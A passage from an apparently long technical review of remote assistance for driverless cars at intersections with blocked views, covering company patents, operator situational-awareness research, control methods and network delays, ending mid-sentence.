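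*Methods and Systems for Providing Incremental Remote Assistance to an Autonomous Vehicle* (European Patent Office, 2023) summarizes another Waymo design, in which the operator places successive waypoints on a picture of the vehicle's surroundings. The software limits where the first waypoint can go based on the vehicle's location, and where the second can go based on either the vehicle's new location or the first waypoint. At the van corner, an operator who has to wait until the car reaches the first waypoint can use the better view from there to place the second. If the operator places both at once, the car may move more smoothly, but both decisions are based on the view from the line.

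Waymo has also worked on helping the operator answer faster. In *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions*, Winter and Nihalani (2025) list obstructed views of signs or pathways among the causes of requests. In their design, the computer shows one or more proposed trajectories, colored by the system's confidence in each, and the operator picks one. The screen can also show the vehicle's predictions about other road users, for example a 90% likelihood that a nearby car will keep its speed and direction. The operator can change or suppress a prediction, and the computer then updates the proposed trajectories.

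This could help if, for example, the software predicts that the van will pull out and the operator can see that nobody is in it. But if the software also displayed a phantom behind the van as a predicted road user, the operator could use the same control to delete it, removing the car's only allowance for hidden traffic. A cautious interface would let operators correct predictions about road users they can see but not delete phantoms.

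Winter and Nihalani also suggest basing recommendations on trajectories that vehicles have already completed successfully at the same place. This makes sense at a construction site, where the cones are in the same position for every car, but at a blind corner the danger varies from minute to minute. If cars that pulled out blind met hidden traffic one time in fifty, as on the quiet road in the earlier example, there would be about an 80% chance that ten in a row met none. The software would then recommend the maneuver because all ten had succeeded.

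They expect that faster assistance could sometimes reach a vehicle before it stops. At the van corner, an early answer would be based on a worse view, because the car sees less than 5 m of the crossing lane when its sensor is 20 m from the centerline.

### Motional's drawn paths and second check

Motional's *Smart Choices* describes how a Motional agent helps a robotaxi that has stopped and not started again. The software has usually generated several options already and needs a person to confirm which is best. The agent draws a path on the screen, and the vehicle checks that the maneuver is still safe before it moves. If a pedestrian has stepped off the curb in the few seconds it took to draw the path, the vehicle stays put, and the agent and the software look for a new solution. Motional aims to provide help within seconds, although a difficult case may take a minute.

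The second check protects well against an out-of-date answer because it uses the vehicle's current sensor data, while the agent works from images that are at least slightly old. At the stop line behind the van, however, the second check would cover the same 8 m of lane as the first.

Motional's vehicles also reject any path that breaks driving rules, such as one over a curb or across a parking lot. Yet one of the company's examples of a vehicle that needs help is one that can only move forward by crossing a lane divider, which would break a traffic rule. If the vehicle rejects every such path, the agent can only look for a legal alternative or wait. *Smart Choices* does not explain whether the agent can permit an exception.

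In a separate post, Motional calls path drawing one of the tools its agents use most. In one illustrated example, a stuck vehicle blocks the robotaxi's way at an intersection. Once it is clear that the vehicle will not move, the robotaxi connects to an agent, who draws a path around it. The example concerns an obstacle that the agent can see, not traffic that the obstacle might hide.

The company uses completed paths to train a model that proposes paths for agents to approve, reasoning that a path driven on a real road certainly worked. That is fair evidence for a path around a stuck car, but most moves past a blind corner succeed by luck, so training data on them would have the same flaw as a record of successful trajectories.

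Motional also describes an algorithm that could decide which requests agents answer first. It gives high priority to crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles. It also considers whether a passenger is aboard, how long the vehicle has been stuck and whether it is simply in a traffic jam. The listed factors do not include how exposed the vehicle's position is. This should matter a great deal at a corner with a blocked view, because a car that has edged into the lane needs an answer sooner than one behind the stop line.

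### What companies confirm about real operations

Waymo wrote in February 2026 that its ADS can use or reject the advice it requests. In 2024, the company wrote that the ADS keeps assessing the scene while it waits and after the answer arrives. According to Waymo, the situation may resolve itself in the meantime, for example if the van drives away. The vehicle may stop despite the operator's advice. It can then resume by itself or, in some cases, wait for a roadside crew to retrieve it.

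Bryant Walker Smith has written that he does not know what Waymo's system does while it awaits remote assistance. Waymo's description explains how the software makes decisions during the wait but not where the car waits, which is the main factor in the risk at a corner with a blocked view.

The industry's main assurance that a bad answer will do no harm is that the vehicle can reject it. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. Zoox adds that this holds even if the operator's images are out of date. The report casts doubt on the claim, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it wrong information. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman also describes a Waymo car that ran a red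 light in January 2024 on an operator's incorrect command.

A blocked view weakens the assurance further, because a vehicle can reject advice as dangerous only if it can detect or assume the danger. At the van corner, the car would also reject the approved move unless its software relaxed the test for hidden traffic that made it stop. If the approval covered only a limited step, the car could disregard a possible hidden car for half a meter and still brake for everything it detects. If the approval covered a path across the road, the car would have to disregard that possibility for the whole crossing. A company that says its vehicles can reject advice should therefore disclose which checks an approval switches off.

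Nobody outside the companies knows how often operators approve a move when the view is blocked. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help vehicles in any situation. His report confirms that remote staff give guidance, approvals and clarifications, but neither it nor Waymo's two accounts mention blocked views. Motional says a blocked sensor can prompt a request but does not describe what the agent then does.

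The patents are weak evidence on this point, because they cover many variations that a company may never build. Winter and Nihalani, for example, allow the "remote" device to be a passenger's own smartphone. Waymo's patents do show that its engineers thought a person could help with a blocked view, and that the company considered the short approved step worth protecting in several countries. The patents do not show that a Waymo operator has ever approved such a step on a public road.

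## How a remote operator comes to understand the scene

The operator has to understand what is happening at the corner before approving even a short move forward. The van blocks the operator's view as well as the software's, so the operator can make a better decision than the software only by interpreting the visible part of the scene better or by getting information elsewhere.

### Three levels of awareness

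The most common definition of situational awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, apply it to people who help vehicles from a distance. At the van corner, the levels would be:

- Perception: the operator notices the van, the stop line, the cross street and any people or vehicles in view.
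- Comprehension: the operator realizes that the van hides part of the lane the car has to cross, and that the 8 m in view are far short of the 44 m the car needs.
- Projection: the operator foresees that a car could come out from behind the van and, at 50 km/h, reach the crossing point 0.6 seconds later.

The operator can easily perceive the van because it fills much of the picture. Comprehending the scene is harder because on a flat image the van looks like an object beside an empty road, and nothing marks the 36 m of road missing from view.

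Projection normally starts from something the observer has perceived. For example, a driver sees a child on the sidewalk, recognizes that the child is chasing a ball and expects the child to run into the road. A remote operator cannot see a hidden car and has to infer from the road layout that one might be there, so the operator can identify everything on the screen correctly and still miss the danger.

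Researchers often test awareness by freezing a simulation or video and asking questions about it. For remote operators, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, first stopped a driving video and asked 10 people to describe in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, used the answers to build a test from 16 videos, with one question per level of awareness. Good questions were hard to write. In a 12-person trial, people could answer a question about why the sun might be a hazard without watching the video. For a blocked corner, a fair test would stop the video at the line and ask where a road user might appear from, without mentioning the van.

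### Joining a stopped car cold

An operator who had watched the car for the previous few minutes would know how busy the cross street was, and might have seen the van's driver carry a parcel into a building. Waymo's assistants do not follow particular cars, so they start without this knowledge. Mutzenich and colleagues describe such an operator as "dropping in" to a scene, and expect them to need longer to understand it than a driver already in the car. They also cite evidence that people operating machines remotely spend up to 30% of their time solely on gaining or regaining awareness.

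The table lists times that Mutzenich and colleagues collected from earlier studies.

| Task | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Take back control from a Level 3 system on the road | Drivers in the car | About 3 s |
| Take back control after using a tablet | Drivers in the car | 5–8 s |
| Become aware of hidden or developing hazards | Drivers | About 8 s |
| Feel safe enough to take over | Drivers in simulated scenes | About 12 s |
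| Reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road | People watching videos | 7–20 s |
| Judge the relative speeds of those cars | People watching videos | 20 s or more |
| Understand why an off-road robot needs help, when the robot reports a failed plan | Remote operators | 29 s |
| Understand why it needs help, when it reports no cause | Remote operators | 162 s |

None of these tasks involved a blocked intersection, and only the last two involved remote operators. Still, an operator who looks at the corner with the van for two seconds and then clicks has probably noticed the van without thinking about what is behind it. Eight seconds is a more realistic minimum, because drivers took that long to become aware of hidden or developing hazards. Someone inside the car would also have had some awareness of the scene before the timing began.

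The gap between 29 and 162 seconds suggests that a good explanation from the vehicle saves a lot of time, though part of the gap may arise because a robot that cannot identify its problem may be in a more confusing situation. But at the van corner, the software can identify exactly why the vehicle stopped. It has already calculated which lane is blocked from view, how many meters are visible and how many it needs. A request containing those three facts would immediately give the operator most of what the comprehension level requires.

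The vehicle can also show the operator what happened before it stopped. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025) tested this idea in a simulator, where 47 people faced typical remote driving tasks in city traffic, with varying amounts of lead time to follow how the situation had developed. Extra lead time helped most in complex situations, and adding sensor data to the video also improved results. The conference version of the study, which has the same title (Reisinger, Wilbrink et al., 2026), calls the question of how remote drivers get up to speed largely unexplored.

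At the van corner, a recording of the approach would show the operator how busy the road is, but no more of the hidden lane, because the car sees even less of it from farther back. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the road carries 300 cars an hour or 30. The chance of meeting a car after pulling out blind is then about 11%, halfway between the one in five calculated earlier for the busy road and the one in fifty for the quiet road. If no car passes during 20 seconds of recording, the quiet road becomes more than four times as likely as the busy one, and the risk falls to about 5%. After a minute with no cars, it is close to 2%.

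The ADS could do this calculation itself, probably more consistently than a person. A person does better when the gap in traffic has a cause that the calculation leaves out. For example, if a red light up the road is holding cars back, a minute without traffic means that a group of cars is about to arrive.

### What a person can add

The usual examples of human help involve things the cameras already show. Shi and colleagues mention classifying an object and interpreting another road user's hand gestures. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a driver might edge through a crowd blocking the road, but not if the crowd had gathered around an injured person. They also cite a British trial in which an automated vehicle stopped because it mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. These examples date from 2021 or earlier, and driving software has improved since, so a person's advantage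 in such cases is probably smaller now.

At the van corner, an operator who sees flashing hazard lights and a delivery worker walking back could predict that the van is about to leave, even without seeing the hidden lane.

A pedestrian standing beyond the van may be able to see traffic that the car's sensors cannot, so a wave forward can be useful to the operator. But the wave is weak evidence, because the pedestrian may only mean "I'm not crossing, go ahead of me" and may not have checked for traffic. An operator who treats it as an all-clear could make a worse decision.

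The closest thing to a direct test is the scale-car experiment by McGill and colleagues, in which the expert did not clearly do better than the software. The expert watched throughout and had no network delay, so a remote operator who had not been watching beforehand would have a harder job.

A different viewpoint would help more than better interpretation. From the stop line, a camera in the front bumper would show 16 m of the lane instead of 8 m. But developers may not place cameras with the operator in mind. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) write that they positioned the sensors on their test vehicle mainly for automated driving and adapted the operator's display to them.

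Another car from the same fleet, waiting on the cross street, could also show the lane, as could a roadside camera if the operator had access to its feed. Suppose the operator uses the camera feed to approve the whole crossing. The video takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator takes two seconds to answer, and the answer takes 0.15 seconds to reach the car. An approaching car at 50 km/h travels 32 m in that time, plus 44 m during the crossing. The camera would have to show at least 76 m of clear lane, and more if the operator took eight seconds.

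A roadside camera also gives the ADS less reason to ask a person, because it could use the feed directly and save the two seconds the operator takes. The operator is then useful only if the ADS cannot process the images or its developer does not trust an outside source enough to let the car act on it.

### What the workstation shows

Shi and colleagues divide the operator's workplace into hardware, such as monitors and a mouse, and software, which may change the sensor data before displaying it. An operator who assists a vehicle can work at an ordinary desk, while one who drives it usually has a steering wheel, pedals and several screens. Either display can combine camera views, a model of the detected surroundings, the vehicle's planned path and the question the operator needs to answer.

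In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts what information an operator needs while helping a vehicle. They used the answers to develop two prototype displays for both remote driving and remote assistance. One always showed the same elements, while the other changed them according to the phase of the process. Thirty-six people then clicked through the prototypes, without a real vehicle. Both displays got good usability ratings, but people rated the changing display higher and finished sooner with it. They did not use the two in random order, so practice may explain the difference.

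The idea suits a blocked corner, where the operator needs different things at different moments. While reading the request, the operator needs the reason for the stop and a recording of the car's approach. While deciding, the operator needs the side camera and the limits of the car's view. Once the car moves, the operator most needs its current path and speed and a way to stop it.

Experienced operators have also tested displays for remote assistance, but without real vehicles. In *Guiding, not Driving*, 14 people evaluated a command-based display over Zoom. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, and the other two had helped develop remote operation systems.

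Kuczma and colleagues tested displays with a real, car-sized vehicle, although participants drove it remotely and on a parking-lot course. The 18 participants, mostly students with little experience of remote operation, drove three laps, each with a different display. One showed three camera feeds. Another showed only data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, as a three-dimensional view from above and behind the vehicle. The third combined the front camera with a top-down lidar view.

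| Display | Usability (out of 100) | Workload (out of 100, lower is better) | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 65 | 43 | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Lidar | 51 | 48 | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Camera and lidar | 78 | 35 | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

People found the combined display significantly easier to use than either alternative. They were significantly faster with it than with lidar alone, but not significantly faster than with the other alternative, and the number of collisions did not differ significantly between displays. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combination "maximizes safety margins", but their collision data do not support this. With every display, participants hit something more than once per lap on average.

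The stopping distances are more relevant to a blocked corner, where the car needs only 45 cm of the crossing lane to complete its view. With cameras alone, people stopped 18 cm farther from the line than with the combined display. This difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the poor sense of depth that a single camera image is known to give. It is also a reason to have the ADS measure a short move forward instead of having the operator judge the distance by eye.

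At the van corner, a lidar view from above would show the lane behind the van as blank, because lidar cannot detect anything through the van either. Kuczma and colleagues also filtered out ground-level points to avoid overloading the operator, and with that filter a clear stretch of road would look blank too. This is a serious flaw, because an operator could easily mistake the hidden lane for an empty one.

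Shading the hidden area on the display would solve this problem. Planners like that of Petroff and colleagues already mark each small cell of the intersection as visible or hidden, so the software has the information to do this. The display could also show the 44 m the car needs to see, so the operator could compare it with the 8 m in view.

The operator must also know which way each camera points. Mutzenich's thesis describes how a robot's operator drove it into a crowd because he thought its camera was facing forward when it was turned 90 degrees to the left. The same mistake is possible at an intersection, where the operator must look left, right and ahead in quick succession. Mutzenich recommends combining video, which helps people understand the immediate surroundings, with a map, which shows where the vehicle is.

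### How the vehicle's message affects the operator

Operators rely heavily on the information the vehicle sends them. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch video feeds from up to nine simulated vehicles and call in another operator when a vehicle needed help. Each feed came with a text message giving the reason for a stop, a timer showing how long the stop had lasted, and a colored border that normally turned amber after 10 seconds. When the message was a request for help, participants called for it 92% of the time. When it was not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time.

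The wording of a request therefore matters. "Stopped for parked vehicle" presents the van as an obstacle, and the operator may look only for a way around it. "View to the left blocked" directs attention to the lane behind the van. If the message is only a proposal to edge forward, the operator might agree without examining the scene.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (the correlation between the length of a stop and the share of people who intervened was 0.83). Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. A car may stand still for minutes at a corner with a blocked view, so an operator could feel growing pressure to approve a move while the danger stays the same. In the experiment, though, intervening only meant calling a colleague, and people might be more careful about sending a car into a road.

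On some stops, Bogg and Birrell left the border unchanged after 10 seconds. Participants then intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles in trouble. They therefore recommend a reassuring message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. That may be good advice for getting an operator's attention, but it would be bad advice once the operator has connected to the car, because the off-road operators who got no explanation took more than five times as long to understand the problem.

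### Field of view, sound and motion

A larger view can distract the operator. Mutzenich showed driving videos to 94 people, with or without a rear-view picture in the top left corner of the screen. People answered questions about the scene less accurately when the rear view was there. However, Mutzenich wrote every question to be answerable without the rear view, so the experiment could not measure any benefit of showing it. An operator would need to see behind a car before letting it reverse away from a truck.

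In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people watching 360-degree driving videos chose a response faster and more accurately with a head-mounted display than with a screen. A headset lets the operator look left by turning their head, which should reduce confusion about where a camera points, but it cannot show any more of the lane behind the van.

Image quality limits what the operator can tell about the visible part of the lane. The cameras used by Kuczma and colleagues each covered about 84 degrees with 960 by 600 pixels, at 15 frames a second. In the middle of such an image, a car 44 m away would be only about 22 pixels wide. At 50 km/h, it would move almost a meter between frames and cross the 8 m of lane visible from the stop line in about nine frames. Commercial robotaxis probably have better cameras, but mobile network bandwidth still limits the quality of the video they can send.

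When the car is stopped, the operator also loses motion parallax, the apparent shift of near objects against far ones that helps people judge distance. A replay of the approach would restore some of it.

Remote driving stations are meant to replace other missing senses. *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) tested a station with three curved 32-inch monitors, headphones, a steering wheel and a seat on a platform that reproduced the car's movements. Eight cameras on the car covered all directions. Twenty people drove it around a small test track at up to 11 km/h, once from inside, once remotely with the seat moving and once remotely with it still. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a similar station for use when a vehicle's detections are too uncertain.

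The moving seat helped people feel the road surface, but it did not significantly improve their driving, workload or awareness. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) suggests that operators of slow vehicles may not need the expensive motion equipment. It would not help an operator deciding about a stationary car.

The gap between sitting in the car and sitting at the station was much larger. People rated their own awareness more than 30% higher in the car, and remote driving raised their perceived workload by about 70% or more. The signal's round trip took 100 to 400 milliseconds, so delay rather than missing senses may explain part of the gap.

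That gap also matters for regulation. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) studied how to move the work of the people inside test vehicles to a remote site in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, part of the British research project Project Endeavour. Each vehicle carried a safety driver and a test assistant, who both continually monitored the surroundings and the vehicle's displays. The UK's code of practice allowed trials without a safety driver on board if a remote operator could have the same level of oversight, but the researchers found it unclear how a company could demonstrate this. If a company used people's own ratings of their awareness, the station in Delft would not have met the standard even at 11 km/h.

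Practice may narrow the gap. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyzes remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas. It found safety-related events, including late braking for traffic signs, most often among drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience. Remote assistants don't drive, so they would need another way to get used to judging distances and speeds on a screen.

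Sound could help at a blocked corner because it can travel around a van, so a person at the stop line may hear a car before seeing it. The station in Delft transmitted sound from a microphone inside the car, beside the driver, where it would pick up little of the traffic outside. An external microphone would be more useful, although it might miss bicycles and quiet electric cars. Mutzenich also varied the sound in the experiment with 94 people, but the questions had to be answerable without it, so the experiment could not test whether operators can hear a hidden car coming.

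## How a remote operator takes control, and what delay does to it

A remote operator can guide the car behind the van by correcting its picture of the scene, clicking a few points, drawing a path or sending a stream of steering commands. The method determines how much the car still checks for itself and how much harm a delay of a few tenths of a second can do. Such a delay can do very little harm when the operator sends a correction, but a great deal when the operator is steering.

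### Six control methods at a blocked corner

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods by how much of the driving software the operator replaces. The table lists them from least to most human involvement.

| Method | What the operator sends | What the vehicle still does |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting perception | A new label for an area, such as "free space" or "obstacle" | Plans and drives as usual with the corrected picture |
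| Choosing a path | A choice among paths the software has computed | Refines the path, avoids obstacles and drives |
| Setting waypoints | Points clicked on a camera image or map | Plans its own movement near the points, around anything it detects |
| Drawing a trajectory | A path with a speed for every point | Follows it, in some systems after a safety check |
| Shared control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Overrides commands that would cause a collision with something it detects |
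| Direct control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Carries them out |

Correcting perception helps when the software has misread something that the cameras show. The vehicle sends its list of detected objects and a grid map, which the operator views in three dimensions with the video laid over them. The operator outlines the mistaken area and approves the change. At the corner, this would release a car that was yielding to the van because it had not recognized that the van was parked. It would not help with the road behind the van, because the software has no data on that stretch and an operator who marked it as free space would be guessing.

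Choosing a path works best when there is an obstacle to go around. The software searches for drivable paths, groups similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. At the van corner, every path straight across would look much the same, because the difficulty there is deciding when to go. The method would help there only if the list also included a right turn or a short advance to the lane's edge.

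Waypoints at least let the operator decide where the car must stop. The car may deviate from them to avoid things it detects, and the operator can do little to change its behavior once it moves, which can lead to slow, stop-and-go driving. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) describes an extension by Cruise, a former robotaxi company, that let operators attach conditions to a path, such as waiting until nearby objects had cleared or a traffic light had turned green. A path with a condition suits a blocked corner better than a path alone. An instruction such as "Go to the edge of the lane, then cross once you can see 44 m" would leave the timing to the ADS, which has fresher data than the operator.

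When the operator sends a trajectory, they set the speed as well as the path, and the car's planner no longer changes either. In one early version, the operator sent segments a few meters long, and the car stopped at the end of each unless the next had arrived. That automatic stop is useful at a corner with a blocked view, as long as the segment ends before the crossing lane. A single trajectory across the lane would be a poor choice because the operator would have to set the speed for the whole crossing before it began.

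In shared control, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, and software in the car overrides any command that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. One version adjusts only the speed and keeps the car a safe distance from cross traffic. Behind the van, the benefit depends on whether the software accounts for phantoms, meaning traffic that might be hidden from the sensors. If it does, it keeps the operator from pulling out, for the same reason that the ADS stopped. If it doesn't, it protects the car only from traffic that the sensors can detect.

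Direct control removes that check too. It is the only one of the six methods that needs no automation in the car, so it still works if the ADS has failed completely. The operator can respond to anything on the screen while the car moves, but the response reaches the car late.

### A handover from request to return

Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, built a complete system around drawn trajectories and tried it on a driverless taxi prototype at a test track in Aldenhoven, Germany. A handover in this system has six steps:

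1. The ADS meets a situation it cannot handle, stops the car and reports the problem through a cloud service. An operator connects and takes over.
2. The operator studies the camera images and a map and clicks points up to the goal, about six or seven for a 60 m route. Software joins them into a smooth curve and assigns a speed to each part of it.
3. The car checks that it can follow the trajectory and that the trajectory is safe. If the check fails, the operator has to draw another.
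4. The operator looks at the scene again and approves the trajectory, or rejects it if the traffic has changed.
5. The car follows the trajectory while the operator watches. The operator can stop it at any time, and it stops by itself if it detects a collision risk or loses the network.
6. The car stops at the end of the trajectory and waits for another. If it has reached the goal, the operator ends the session and the ADS drives on.

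Control changes hands only while the car is stopped, so it is always clear whether the ADS or the operator is driving. Every trajectory therefore has to end somewhere the car can wait. At the van corner, it could end at the edge of the crossing lane or well beyond the far side, but not in between. The operator could end it at the edge and hand control back there. The ADS would then have a better view and could send the operator another request or wait.

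The car's safety check in the third step also comes before the operator's second look, so it may be several seconds old when the car starts to move. After that, the car relies on its automatic stop. Motional's second check comes just before the vehicle moves, so it uses fresher data.

Brettin and colleagues add that the operator can hand control back to the ADS only where conditions are within the design limits of both the ADS and the remote system. The operator could do so on the far side of the van's intersection, which is an ordinary street, but not halfway through a construction site if the ADS could not have driven there itself.

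### Comparisons between the methods

Most published studies compare one method with direct control. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) compared all six. Eight experts from industry and research watched simulated videos of five situations and ranked the methods for each. Two of the situations took place at intersections. In one, a badly parked car stood at the entry to an intersection, and the automated car kept waiting for it to go first. In the other, the automated car had to turn left at a T-junction through gaps in busy oncoming traffic. The table gives the rankings, with 1 as the best. The last two columns are averages over all five situations.

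| Method | Parked car at the entry | Left turn through traffic | Robustness to network problems | Operator's control over the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting perception | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Choosing a path | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Setting waypoints | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drawing a trajectory | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared control | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Direct control | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The corner with the van combines the two intersection problems. A remote assistant may first need to correct the software's perception so that it treats the van as parked. The vehicle then has to find a moment to cross, which the experts thought was better handled by remote driving. They preferred remote driving wherever blocked views or changing traffic would require several decisions in a row, because a remote assistant usually cannot change an input after sending it. Half of them thought that correcting perception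 could not solve the left turn at all.

The same experts ranked shared and direct control, the methods they preferred for a junction with moving traffic, as the most vulnerable to network problems such as delay, because both depend on continuous input. Their preference for a steering wheel is an informed opinion that Brecht and colleagues did not test. Nobody in the workshop operated anything or experienced a delay, and none of the five situations had traffic hidden behind an obstruction. In Waymo's patent, the operator can instead make several decisions in a row by approving short steps, without a steering wheel.

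Brecht and colleagues recommend that a fleet have shared control, path choice and perception correction. The experts judged shared control the most widely applicable of the three. They expected operators to finish fastest when correcting perception or choosing a path, assuming an operator can disconnect right after giving input. At a blocked corner, the operator can do that only if the ADS can manage everything that follows.

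Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested three of the methods with 23 participants, who had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation. Participants guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane highway by choosing among suggested paths, clicking waypoints or dragging the mouse to draw a path. Each person tried every method with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, and had two minutes to deal with all of them.

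| Method | Usability (out of 100) | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | Satisfaction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a path | 82 | 6.1 | −1.20 |
| Clicking waypoints | 65 | 8.0 | −0.52 |
| Dragging a path | 58 | 9.7 | −0.01 |

Choosing a path was clearly the best method. People missed more requests as the number of simultaneous requests rose, and with four at once they missed far more when they had to drag paths. Colley and colleagues also write that choosing a path led to "lower satisfaction" and that people were most satisfied with two requests at once. They seem to have misread their own scale in both cases, because low scores on it are good. By their figures, choosing a path was the most satisfying method, and people were less satisfied with two requests than with one.

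"Trajectory guidance" also means different things in the two projects. In the roadworks study, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions, so Colley and colleagues count the method as remote assistance. In the survey by Majstorović and colleagues, the operator also sets the speed, and the method counts as remote driving. The poor result for dragging a path therefore shows mainly that drawing one with a mouse is laborious, not what happens when an operator takes over the planning.

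The roadworks study had no network delay, and at least one of the suggested paths was always right. Neither is true at a blocked corner, but the results on divided attention probably still apply. With two or more requests, participants spent over a quarter of their viewing time on a second screen, and each stopped car waited longer for help. A car behind the stop line can wait, but an operator supervising a car as it edges into a lane cannot look away for a quarter of the time. A control center should therefore give that operator no other vehicle until the car is clear.

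In one of two comparisons that used physical vehicles, Wolf and colleagues had seven experts drive a one-tenth-scale car around a track about 30 m long using a steering wheel, a mouse and keyboard, and a touchscreen. With the steering wheel, they controlled direction and speed at the same time. With the other two, they first marked a path and then controlled the speed along it. The steering wheel was significantly faster, but the experts preferred to handle path and speed separately. Nobody hit anything, though the track had no traffic and the car went no faster than 0.35 m/s.

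At Aldenhoven, Majstorovic and colleagues had one experienced operator guide the full-size taxi prototype, with passengers aboard, around a construction site 14 times. The operator steered directly for the first seven runs and drew trajectories for the next seven, so practice may have favored the drawn trajectories. With drawn trajectories, the car stayed farther from obstacles and braked more smoothly, while direct steering gave a smoother path. The car averaged 4.1 km/h with direct steering and 4.3 km/h with drawn trajectories, although the operator could have gone up to 36 km/h.

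That caution would be a problem at the van corner. At 4.3 km/h, the speed that felt comfortable on the test track, the car would take more than eight seconds to cover the 10 m it needs to get clear. Another car approaching at 50 km/h would travel about 116 m in that time, so the remote operator would need to see about that far. The ADS accelerates steadily and needs to see only 44 m.

### What companies let their staff do

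Most companies do not let remote staff drive their vehicles. May Mobility told Markey that its agents have no access to the systems that govern speed, braking, steering or path. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration commands, which the company says also keeps out attackers. When Motional's agents cannot resolve a situation, the car stays where it is and the company may send a field crew.

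Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph as a last resort. According to its letter, the ADS has to grant access, and the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any command. The system also limits acceleration. The letter is inconsistent about when an operator can take control, giving a speed of 2 mph or less in one place and requiring a stationary car in another. It also leaves out how control returns to the ADS. If that requires a stationary car too, a Tesla that a person had driven into a busy road would have to stop there before it could drive itself away.

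*Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States that deals with crashes, police and towing, could move a stopped car remotely. This restriction evidently applies to the 2 mph tool for getting off a fast road, because ordinary assistants can suggest a path for a stopped car to follow, which the ADS may decline.

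Vay, a German company, has remote drivers bring rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. Wolf and colleagues name Vay and Fernride as start-ups that have already built businesses on direct control. When a van blocks the view at a corner, a Vay car has no ADS that could stop and ask for help. The remote driver is already driving, and edges forward by eye.

### How far traffic moves during the delay

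Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's input. Most companies gave only the time a signal spends in transit. The table lists the one-way times his office collected. The last column shows how far a car travels in each time at 50 km/h (31 mph), and a dash means that the office lists no figure.

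| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.4–1.9 m (worst case 6.9 m) |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | – | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | – | 4.2 m |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 ms | – | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
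| Aurora and Tesla | – | – | – |

The figures are not fully comparable. Waymo reports a median, so half of its signals take longer, and it gave no worst case. A single number can also mislead, since Motional's camera images take almost four times as long to reach the operator as the operator's answer takes to get back.

The operator takes much longer to respond than any of these delays. If an operator answers in five seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in that time. Five seconds is quick, since drivers need about eight seconds to become aware of hidden hazards. Transit times bring the total to 5.3 seconds, or 74 m, from one of Waymo's US centers and 5.5 seconds, or 76 m, from a center abroad. Moving the operator from the Philippines to Arizona would save less than 3 m, while answering one second sooner would save 14 m.

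Senator Edward J. Markey's office criticizes Waymo for its slower connection to staff abroad and argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle is in danger. This is a weak argument about approvals, because the extra delay is small compared with the time a person takes to think. It would be a strong one if the staff abroad steered the vehicles, but they do not. The office reports that no federal rule limits the delay and that Markey has announced a bill to set a standard for it. A standard that covered only the time signals spend in transit would miss more than 90% of the delay in a five-second approval.

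### Approvals that arrive too late

Pedestrians, as well as cross traffic, can make an approval out of date. In the 5.3 seconds before it takes effect, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h moves more than 7 m, and a child running at 10 km/h moves almost 15 m. The operator can reliably confirm only things that will still be true by then, such as that the van is empty or the road ahead is closed.

The earlier example of a roadside camera also shows how long an approval to cross stays valid. If the camera shows D meters of empty lane and the crossing takes as long as a car at 50 km/h needs for 44 m, the approval is good for

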